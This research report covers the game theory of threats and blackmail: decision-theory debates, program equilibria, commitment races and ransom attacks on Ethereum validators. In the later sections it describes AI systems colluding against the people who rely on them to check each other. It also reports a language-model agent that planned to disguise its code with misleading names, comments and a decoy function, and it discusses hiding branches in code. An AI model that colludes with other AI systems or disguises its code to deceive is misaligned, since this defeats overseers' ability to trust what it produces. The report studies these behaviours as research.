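No real blackmailer predicts perfectly, so a target that refuses will sometimes receive a letter by mistake. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the blackmailer has the same chance, e, of mistaking a refuser for a payer as of mistaking a payer for a refuser. A payer receives a letter with probability 1 − e and loses D each time. A refuser receives one with probability e and loses H. Refusing is the better policy when

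eH < (1 − e)D, which rearranges to e < D/(D + H).

With D = $1,000 and H = $1,000,000, refusing loses less on average than paying only if the predictor is right more than about 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a payer loses $990 on average and a refuser loses $10,000. The next table shows the results for other sums.

| Demand | Damage if the target refuses | Accuracy above which refusing is the better policy |
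|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.0% |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 90.9% |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 66.7% |

As in the first section, only the ratio of the demand to the damage matters. In that section's running example, the predictor must be right more than 83.3% of the time. Few people could predict a stranger's response with 99.9% accuracy, but being right two times in three is much easier.

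A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because mistaking a payer for a refuser saves the payer $1,000, while mistaking a refuser for a payer costs the refuser $1,000,000. If the blackmailer overlooks half of all payers, payers lose only $500 on average, so refusing is the better policy only if she wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 2,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider only one kind of mistake, in which the blackmailer threatens someone who will refuse to pay. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so their functional agent refuses, even when it receives one of the mistaken letters. It pays if the error rate is high enough. They give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, which must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% a refuser loses only $110 on average.

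Mistakes also matter to the blackmailer, because publication ruins her too. Suppose half of her possible targets would pay and she predicts which ones with 99% accuracy. Then 99% of her letters reach payers, but she loses $1,000,000 on each of the others, for an average loss of $9,010 per letter. Blackmail is profitable only if her accuracy is above 99.9%, which is also the level at which refusing becomes the better policy for her targets.

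That match depends on her having as much to lose as the target and on half of all targets paying. If publication cost her only $10,000, she would profit at any accuracy above 90.9%. At 99% she would gain an average of $890 per letter, and refusers would still lose about ten times as much as payers. An agent that expects to face blackmailers like this should have a policy of paying, even by the standards of functional decision theory.

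### Refusing once the letter has arrived

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* to refusing even when the predictor is extremely reliable. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theorists point out that people who refuse rarely receive blackmail letters, but Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for a victim who already has one.

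Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory makes agents better off, and Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents one compares. If a blackmailer assesses a million payers and a million refusers and is wrong about one person in 10,000, about 100 refusers receive letters and lose $1,000,000 each, which averages $100 across all refusers. Nearly all the payers receive letters, and payers lose almost $1,000 on average. Refusers therefore do better as a group, but among people who receive a letter, each refuser loses a thousand times as much as each payer.

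A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if the predictor is perfect, no refuser ever receives a letter, so the comparison that favours payers describes an impossible situation. If the predictor is fallible, some refusers do receive letters, but this is rare, and refusers still do better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He would rather judge a theory by how well agents do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He accepts the commenter's arithmetic but does not think a population average settles what one person with a letter should do.

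Another commenter quoted a reply by dxu, a LessWrong user, who argued that the person reading the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the target. If the reader refuses, the blackmailer probably never sent the letter, so the scene is probably only a possibility the blackmailer considered. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. The suggestion is most plausible if the blackmailer predicts by running a simulation that the simulated target cannot tell from reality. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for a predictor who works from notes on scratch paper, and in that case the reader has no reason to wonder whether he exists only in the prediction.

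The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism in 2019. In his example, someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill whoever takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, whose error rate is one in a trillion trillion, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, since people who would take it almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill finds this absurd because the person can see the bomb. Defenders answer that the policy does well in all but one case in a trillion trillion. As with the letter, the two sides disagree about whether to judge the policy across all the situations it could lead to or only in the one that occurred.

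Schwarz also doubts that anyone can carry out the calculation that functional decision theory requires. If the theory recommends refusing, then "functional decision theory recommends paying" is a false mathematical statement, yet the agent has to work out what would happen if it were true. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working this out, and assume that the agent knows which facts depend on its decision procedure. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays. That supposition isn't mathematically impossible, and in a simple blackmail case it seems to lead to the same answer.

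He adds that an agent can deter blackmail without functional decision theory if it has the right desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying her will refuse for ordinary causal reasons. In the mechanical case, the satisfaction of refusing would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him. A blackmailer who predicts this leaves him alone, and if she makes a mistake, he still gets something he wants. But an agent cannot always choose its desires, and a taste for revenge may lead it into fights it would do better to avoid.

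Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every situation, since someone could always punish people for using a particular one. They claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. Schwarz replies that they have not defined fairness independently of their own theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a precise definition is lacking.

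### Telling threats from offers

Even an agent that wants to refuse every threat has to recognise one. Suppose a patient will lose 500 without a medicine. In one case, a thief steals the patient's supply and asks for 100 to give it back. In another, the patient has no supply, and a seller asks for 100. In both cases the patient must choose between losing 100 and losing 500, so an agent that considers only these payoffs cannot distinguish the thief from the seller.

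In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse for the recipient than that course would have been, while an offer makes agreeing better. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

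A target choosing a policy can use a different baseline, namely what the other party would have done if certain of a refusal. The thief would have left the medicine alone, so a visible policy of refusal saves the patient 100. The seller would have kept his stock, so the same policy leaves the patient without medicine and 400 worse off than if he had bought it. A functional agent can make this comparison without deciding what counts as a threat, but it needs to know how the other party would have behaved.

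This test can disagree with a moral one. Suppose a boatman demands $10,000 to rescue a drowning swimmer. If he morally ought to help for free, his demand is a threat on Nozick's account. But a policy of refusing helps the swimmer only if the boatman would rescue someone he knew would never pay. If he would leave instead, the swimmer should pay, even if the boatman is behaving badly.

Ordinary bargaining is harder to classify. Parfit counted it as a threat when someone says he will not cooperate unless he gets the largest share, because carrying this out would be worse for both sides. By the same definition, a shopkeeper threatens a customer who would pay up to $80 for a coat if he holds out for $60 when the coat cost him $40. If the shopkeeper would accept $50 from someone he knew would refuse to pay more, the customer gains by being known to refuse, but if he would sell the coat to somebody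 else instead, the customer only loses the coat. People and language models have to judge which case they are in without seeing what the other party would have done.

Threateners can also exploit the distinction. Someone who comes to enjoy blowing up cars is no longer making a threat in Schelling's sense when he demands money to leave a car alone, because he has his own reason to destroy it. A target that refuses only threats might therefore pay him, which would give threateners a reason to acquire such tastes or hire someone who already has them. To respond well, the target would need to know where his taste came from. If he acquired it because earlier targets paid, a visible policy of refusing people like him could have discouraged him from developing it. If he has always enjoyed blowing up cars, refusing to pay him will only get the car destroyed.

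## Programs that read each other's code

A blackmailer has to predict a person's response from what she knows of his character. If the target is a computer program and she has its source code, she can read what it will do. If the blackmailer is also a program, the target may be able to read her code too, which makes her commitment to carry out threats as visible as its policy of refusing them.

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts, and nobody can change a program after submitting it. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. The definition comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004).

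### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Tennenholtz's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose their actions directly will both defect and get 0.

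Now let them submit programs instead, and suppose both submit this one:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein described this program before Tennenholtz did, the earliest in 1984.

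The program only compares two files, so it does not have to predict anything, but this also makes it fragile. If two designers have the same intentions but one names a variable differently, their programs will defect against each other.

### Proofs instead of exact copies

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that examine what the other program does instead of how its code is written. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

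It is harder to see what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95% expected both searches to fail. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. The argument has four steps:

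1. Suppose there were a short proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find it, and each would then cooperate.
2. So if the statement "both programs cooperate" has a short proof, it is true. The proof system can establish this much from the two programs' code, without knowing whether such a proof exists.
3. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The theorem works by constructing a sentence that refers to its own provability, and this single self-reference replaces the endless chain.
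4. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplied a version of the theorem for programs with limited computing power. The two programs do not need the same text, or even the same programming language, to cooperate.

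Two copies of CUPOD, which stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defect against each other, because the same four steps let them prove that they both will. This happens even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so looks friendlier than DUPOC. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, answered this for a particular proof system and checked the answer by computer. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and their proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must do opposite things when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

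Searching every possible proof takes far too long in practice, though Critch and colleagues expect better search methods to help. A program could also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. Two programs that always ran each other would never finish, because each run would start another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by cooperating without running a simulation in a small share of cases, and otherwise copying what the opponent does in the simulation. If that share is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. With three players and the same share, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

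### The threat game in code

The three-move threat game from the first section can also be a program game. The threatener's program decides whether to make a threat and what to do after a refusal, and the target's program decides whether to concede. Consider two programs for each side:

```
CHECKER (threatener)
    if there is a proof that the target will concede to this program:
        threaten, and harm the target if it refuses
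    else:
        make no threat

PUNISHER (threatener)
    threaten, and harm the target if it refuses

REFUSER (target)
    refuse

CAREFUL PAYER (target)
    if there is a proof that the threatener will threaten this program
    and harm it for refusing:
        concede
    else:
        refuse
```

With the payoffs from the first section, the four pairings turn out as follows. The threatener's payoff comes first.

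| | Refuser | Careful Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | No threat (0, 0) | Threat and concession (90, −100) |
| Punisher | Threat, refusal and harm (−30, −500) | Threat and concession (90, −100) |

When Checker meets Careful Payer, Checker makes the threat and Careful Payer gives in, provided that both programs search long enough for proofs. Checker threatens only if it can prove that the target will pay, and Careful Payer pays only if it can prove that it would suffer for refusing. Each program searches for a proof about the other, just as two DUPOCs do, and the same argument shows that both searches succeed.

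Two of the four pairings are program equilibria: neither player can gain by switching to any other program, including those not in the table. If the target submits Refuser and the threatener submits Checker, there is no threat. The threatener would lose at least 10 by threatening Refuser, and the target already has its best possible payoff. If the threatener submits Punisher and the target submits Careful Payer, the target pays. The target would lose 500 instead of 100 by refusing, and the threatener already has its best possible payoff.

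Checker and Careful Payer do not form an equilibrium, because the target can save 100 by switching to Refuser. Checker threatens Careful Payer because Careful Payer pays under proof. If the target deletes that condition from its code, Checker does not threaten it.

Another possible target, Tester, runs the threatener's program against Refuser and concedes only if the threatener would harm Refuser. It therefore pays Punisher and loses 100. It refuses Checker, which then makes no threat, so Tester loses nothing. Against either program, Tester does at least as well as both Refuser and Careful Payer.

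Tester is still a poor choice if the threatener can read it before choosing a program. A threatener who sees Tester submits Punisher and gains 90, while one who sees Refuser can do no better than stay away. But if the threatener has already submitted Punisher, the target loses 400 more with Refuser than with Tester, so the better choice depends on which side commits first.

The target also has to make its refusal easy to verify. Checker threatens a target only if it can prove that the target will concede. A threatener with the opposite default threatens unless it can prove that the target will refuse, so it would threaten every target whose code is too complicated to analyse. A target with such code that would refuse would then suffer the harm that its policy should have prevented. It would do better to put its rule about threats in a short, separate part of the program that runs before anything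 else.

### A theorem with too many answers

The two equilibria are part of a much larger set. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if everyone else tried to minimize its payoff. He called this amount the player's threat point.

In the threat game, the threatener can always get 0 by making no threat, so its threat point is 0. The target's is −100, because paying is the best it can do against a committed threatener. The theorem therefore covers the outcome without threats, the one in which the target always pays, and many others. In one of these, the threatener makes a threat half the time and the target always pays, which gives them 45 and −50 on average.

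Some of the stable outcomes are wasteful. Suppose the threatener makes a threat one time in four, the target concedes to a quarter of the threats, and the threatener carries out the rest. The threatener gains nothing on average, because 25% is its break-even concession rate. The target loses an average of 100, as much as if it conceded every time. Both could do at least as well without any threats, yet neither can gain by changing only its own program.

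Tennenholtz's construction shows how programs can enforce such an arrangement. Both players submit the same text, which specifies each player's part and what to do if the other player submits a different text. If the target deviates, the threatener's program makes the threat and carries it out if the target refuses. If the threatener deviates, the target's program refuses everything. A player who deviates therefore gets no more than its threat point. The punisher loses nothing in equilibrium because the punishments are never carried out.

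Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a related result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. The original folk theorems were about players who meet repeatedly, but the four proved theirs for a single meeting between two players who can make commitments conditional on each other's. According to Critch and colleagues, the four had human institutions in mind more than software, and they also let players decide whether to reveal their commitments.

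Such commitments already exist in ordinary commerce. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match competitors' prices. If every seller makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting, so all can charge the monopoly price. Being able to read each other's commitments therefore benefits the sellers and makes their customers pay more.

The folk theorem makes cooperation possible for two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less encouraging for the target of a threat, because readable code makes both a policy of refusal and a policy of punishing refusal believable, and the theorem does not determine which the players will adopt.

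One way to choose between equilibria is to ask which programs would spread if successful ones became more common. Suppose many threateners and targets meet at random, using only the four programs in the table. Checker and Punisher do equally well against Careful Payer, but Punisher loses 30 whenever it meets Refuser, so Checker should spread once some targets refuse. Refuser does better than Careful Payer as long as fewer than one threatener in five is a Punisher. That fraction is D/H, the demand divided by the harm, which is also the limit given in the first section for a policy of refusal.

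This favours the outcome without threats only if Punishers are rare at the start. If almost every target is a Careful Payer, Punishers lose almost nothing and have no reason to disappear. Adding Testers gives Punishers an advantage, because a Punisher gains 90 from each Tester and a Checker gains nothing. Targets that adapt sensibly to each threatener can therefore keep Punishers profitable.

### When the reading may be wrong

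So far, every program has read the other's code correctly. In practice, a threatener may have an old version of the target's program or misunderstand the current one. Even rare mistakes of this kind could do serious damage to a visible policy, since Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that slight noise can destroy the whole value of committing first.

His argument applies to threats. Suppose a threatener misreads the target's policy 1% of the time, and 1% of threateners ignore the reading and threaten everyone. If the other threateners are certain that the target will refuse, they will dismiss any reading of "concede" as a mistake and stay away. But then the target can switch to conceding without attracting more threats, and it saves 400 each time an indiscriminate threatener appears. The target would therefore switch, so the other threateners were wrong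 to be certain.

If neither side randomises, the target always concedes and threateners always threaten in the only equilibrium. A target that switched to refusing would still be threatened, because threateners would assume that a reading of "refuse" was one of the occasional errors.

This version of the argument depends on the indiscriminate threateners. Without them, a target that refuses and is never threatened would gain nothing by secretly becoming a payer. A few are enough, such as ransomware gangs that attack whatever they can break into.

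Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that when noise is slight, there is also an equilibrium with some randomisation whose outcome is close to that of perfectly visible commitment, and they argued that players have good reason to settle on it.

In the example, the target almost always submits a program that refuses, but about once in 300 times it submits one that concedes. When the threatener reads a program as conceding, it therefore has a 25% chance of being right. This is exactly its break-even rate, so it is indifferent between threatening and not threatening, and it threatens after about 4% of such readings. This small risk is enough to stop the target from conceding more often. The target loses about 5.2 on average, compared with 5 if everyone could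 read its refusal perfectly and 100 in Bagwell's equilibrium.

Slight errors in reading therefore need not ruin a policy of refusal, as long as threateners act on what they read instead of on their prior expectations. In the earlier calculation about predictors, a refuser suffered only when the predictor made a mistake, but in Bagwell's equilibrium a refuser suffers even when the threatener reads its policy correctly, because the threatener does not believe the reading.

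Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result for players with much poorer information about each other's programs. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. If both players can do this, and neither randomises, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, in which players choose actions directly, because a player cannot tell from what it sees of the other program what that program will do.

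Their example is testing a program without access to its code. A tester learns only how the program behaves on the inputs tried, and it can behave differently on others. A threatener could send a target sham demands, for example, and find that it refuses all of them. But if the target can tell sham demands from real ones, it can refuse the shams and still pay real demands, so a threatener who knows this should give the test little weight.

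### An experiment with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also modelled cases in which programs can read each other's code, but imperfectly. They were concerned about collusion, in which AI systems that should check each other's work instead cooperate against the people relying on them. They modelled collusion as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1 used above.

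The model has eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, two that always do the same thing, and several that simulate their opponents. A program receives the probability that it faces each of the eight, rather than its opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would want to cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its caution level. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1.

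The researchers produced this information using behavioural or syntactic signals. Behavioural signals make programs hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, while syntactic signals do so if their code has a similar structure. For each combination of transparency and caution, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

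| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population ended in full cooperation at or above these levels, and none did below them. For example, with behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, all populations defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even with perfect transparency. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations kept cycling among four of the programs instead of settling on defection or full cooperation.

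The sharp thresholds depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics. The results of two pairings depend on whether a program can prove, within a fixed length, that another program's search of about the same length will fail. Duclaux and colleagues assumed for their main results that it cannot. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. With perfect transparency, 95.9% of 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation under this assumption, compared with 100% under the main one.

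The experiment did not include threats, and its results may not apply to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can gain when each verifies that the other will cooperate. In the threat game their interests conflict, because the target wants its refusal to be visible and the threatener wants its punishment to be visible. More transparency could help either of them, depending on whose program the other side can read better. The model could still be adapted to study threats. A threatener's break-even concession rate works like a caution level, because it sets how probable a concession must be before the threatener acts. A version with Checkers, Punishers and Refusers could measure how much transparency it takes before threats disappear, if they do.

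### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs in these games themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. To test reading, they first asked 12 models whether each of 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions of the strategies with the class names hidden and versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

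OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code, 88.0% with class names hidden and 84.2% with all names scrambled. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step, scored 86.3%, 87.6% and 81.7% on the same three versions. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right when it had to answer immediately and 79.7% when it could reason first. Models made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably read code better.

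In the running example, refusing is the better policy if the threatener predicts correctly more than 83.3% of the time. All three of o4-mini's scores are slightly above that, but predicting whether a program will give in to a threat may be easier or harder than the task the models faced.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model called Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and gain a point for each coin they collect, but when a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Each match lasted ten meta-rounds. Before each meta-round, the model could see the opponent's previous program and write a new one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

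The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with the option of deceiving its opponents when that helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. By its classification, the deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, while cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what their opponents had done before. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, although cooperative agents lost something to them.

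In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always moved by a simple, predictable rule. It planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move and choose its own accordingly. It also planned to disguise this with harmless-looking function names, a comment calling the program a slightly improved version of the simple rule, and a decoy function that would never run. The finished program did look one move ahead, but it contained neither the comment nor the decoy.

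The agents' programs analysed their opponents' code during play most in the first meta-round, and later programs mostly reacted to the history of the game. The agents still adapted to each other, because they could study the opponent's last program before writing their next one. Only 9.9% of the later strategies showed no clear link to what the opponent had submitted before.

The researchers also calculated which types of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced the other two. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. As with threats, the outcome depends on the initial mix of agents.

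Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner separately tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could avoid the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. They asked it to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents, and the two programs in each match were written independently. Across ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Two programs that followed this advice would keep cooperating even if they learned nothing from each other's code.

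None of these games involved threats, which would give both sides stronger reasons to disguise their code. A target would gain by showing code that refuses threats while hiding a branch that gives in when the harm is severe, and a threatener would gain by hiding a branch that backs down behind code that appears to punish refusal. A program that acts only on what it can prove about the other's code would not be fooled by either disguise, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test whether programs written by language models can do this.

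## Threateners who commit themselves first

A threatener's main counter-strategy to a known policy of refusal is to bind itself to make the threat and carry it out, whatever the target's policy is. Punisher follows this strategy in the program game.

### Whose commitment comes first

Suppose that either side can commit itself before the three-move game begins. With the payoffs from the first section, the result depends on what each side knew when it committed:

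| Before the game | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side commits | 0 | 0 |
| The target commits to refuse, and the threatener sees this in time | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener commits, and the target sees this in time | 90 | −100 |
| Each commits before seeing the other's commitment | −30 | −500 |

Let v be the chance that the threatener learns of the target's commitment in time, and suppose the threatener will otherwise commit itself. The target loses (1 − v) × 500 on average by committing and 100 by waiting and paying, so it should commit only if v is above 80%. The threatener needs only a 25% chance of being first to break even, because it gains 90 if the target sees its commitment in time and loses 30 if the target has already committed.

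The target's one advantage is that it can announce its policy years before any particular threatener turns up. A threatener who has committed to threaten everyone must also threaten the targets that had already committed to refuse. If those make up more than 75% of targets, the threatener loses money on average, even if all the rest pay.

At a workshop in 2010, Yudkowsky presented a model of a threatener who commits first. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess. Revealing it would cost each of them 100, and she can pay him 10. He considers revealing it only if she does not pay, only if she pays, always, or never. For each plan, he assumes she will treat it as settled and choose her best reply. She pays only under the first plan, so he adopts it and gains 10. His own loss from a scandal does not affect his choice, however large it is, because she pays and he never has to reveal the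 affair.

The countess loses because the model lets the baron choose a plan with her reply in mind but doesn't let her do the same to him. If she could commit to refusing before he chose his plan, and he had to take that as given, he would not threaten her. Her brother could also protect her by committing to shoot the baron if he tries blackmail. The model therefore shows how much the first move is worth, but it assumes the baron has it.

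The better predictor does not necessarily get to commit first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage. If an AI system can predict people perfectly but they cannot predict it, a person can make a commitment knowing that the system will notice and have to adapt.

### Holding Ethereum validators to ransom

Cryptocurrency gives criminals new ways to make their word reliable. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network in which computers called validators approve transactions. The owner of each validator deposits 32 ETH, the network's currency, and loses part of it if the validator appears to cheat, a penalty called slashing. The validator's signing key is in constant use online, but the owner can keep offline the withdrawal key, which releases the deposit.

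Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, consider an attacker who has stolen only the signing key. He cannot take the deposit but can trigger the slashing penalty, for instance by running the same key on a second machine. The owner cannot escape by withdrawing the validator, because that takes at least 27 hours and the attacker can trigger the penalty in the meantime.

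Under the rules of 2023, slashing immediately cost each validator 1 ETH. Smaller charges over the next 36 days added about 0.1 ETH in a network of 500,000 validators. A special penalty then took a share of the validator's deposit equal to three times the fraction of all deposits slashed at around the same time. If only one validator was slashed, this penalty was almost nothing, so the total harm, H, was about 1.1 ETH. If an attacker triggered slashing on a sixth of the network, the special penalty would take half of each slashed validator's deposit, or 16 ETH.

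A victim considering paying has to worry that the attacker will take the money and trigger slashing anyway. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met, removes this worry. The victim pays the ransom, R, into the contract and registers her validators to leave the network. If they leave without a penalty, the contract pays the attacker. Otherwise it returns her money. Let ζ be the attacker's cost of triggering slashing, minus any reward the network pays him for reporting the offence. Once the money is in the contract, he gets R by leaving the validators alone and −ζ by attacking them, so he keeps his promise if R > −ζ.

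Let V be the value of the victim's deposits and f her cost of raising and transferring the money. If she is sure that a refusal will bring slashing, she pays when

V − R − f > V − H, which rearranges to R < H − f.

The attacker therefore demands just under H − f. If f is 0.05 ETH, that is about 1.05 ETH for one validator. He can estimate this figure from the network's rules and history, whereas a ransomware gang has to guess how much a company values its files.

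The victim must make sure the contract pays only after her validators have left. If it pays as soon as they join the queue to leave, the attacker can collect and still trigger slashing. If it pays him to hold off for a fixed period, he keeps the key and can demand more when the period ends.

The contract makes the attacker's promise believable, but it does not make his threat more believable. After a refusal, he triggers slashing only if he gains by it, which requires ζ to be negative. Bhudia and colleagues think this is likely because of the reporting reward, though they note that he cannot be sure of reporting the offence first. If ζ is positive, he does better by walking away. If ζ is negative, he would attack even an owner who he knew would never pay, so a policy of refusal could not deter him, and he is not making a threat in Schelling's sense. He can prove that he holds the key by signing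 a message with it, but this shows only that he can do the harm.

The attacker could commit himself to carrying out the threat. Bhudia and colleagues sketch contract logic that automatically triggers slashing if the ransom has not arrived by the deadline. If the attacker handed the key to such a program and proved that he could no longer stop it, a victim who didn't pay would face certain slashing, even if slashing cost the attacker money. An owner who wanted to commit first to refusing payment would have to do so before the theft, and the thief would have to check for that commitment. The network has a simpler defence. It can lower the penalty, which also lowers the largest ransom. Bhudia and colleagues suggest cutting the fixed part of the penalty, which gives criminals their hold over small owners, and keeping the special penalty to discourage large-scale cheating. They acknowledge that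 lower penalties might make the network less secure.

### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before the other does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to any commitment they learn of, even one made to exploit them. Each such agent wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, so it risks committing before it has thought carefully.

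The result can be disastrous even if both agents only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently, one by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they must divide 10 units of a resource, and the second agent can use at most 6. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the first gets 6.25 and the second 3.75. If the first agent has committed to fight for 6.25 and the second for 5, no division satisfies both because their demands total 11.25.

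Kokotajlo calls his claims strong but weakly held, and he supports them with argument and imagined cases. He accepts that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But people find it hard to commit themselves, whereas a program might do so by changing its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she had been physically able to commit to it.

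### Refusing to adapt

A target can try to avoid a race to commit first by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned of any commitment. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. If threateners commit only because they expect targets to adapt, an updateless agent that refuses threats gives them no reason to commit, just as an agent using functional decision theory gives a perfect predictor no reason to send the letter in the mechanical blackmail problem.

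This fails if too many threats still come from threateners who committed without considering the target's policy, or who misjudged it. Threateners can be updateless too. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have the same incentive to do it too early. The quality of their policy then depends on the beliefs they held at the time. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

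A target could also consider a threatener's history. It could pay threateners who would threaten even a target certain to refuse, unless they had become that way to exploit its willingness to pay. In the previous section, Tester paid every Punisher, which gave threateners a reason to submit one. With the added condition, the target refuses a threatener who deliberately becomes a Punisher, and that threatener loses 30. The target still saves 400 by paying a threatener who was always indiscriminate.

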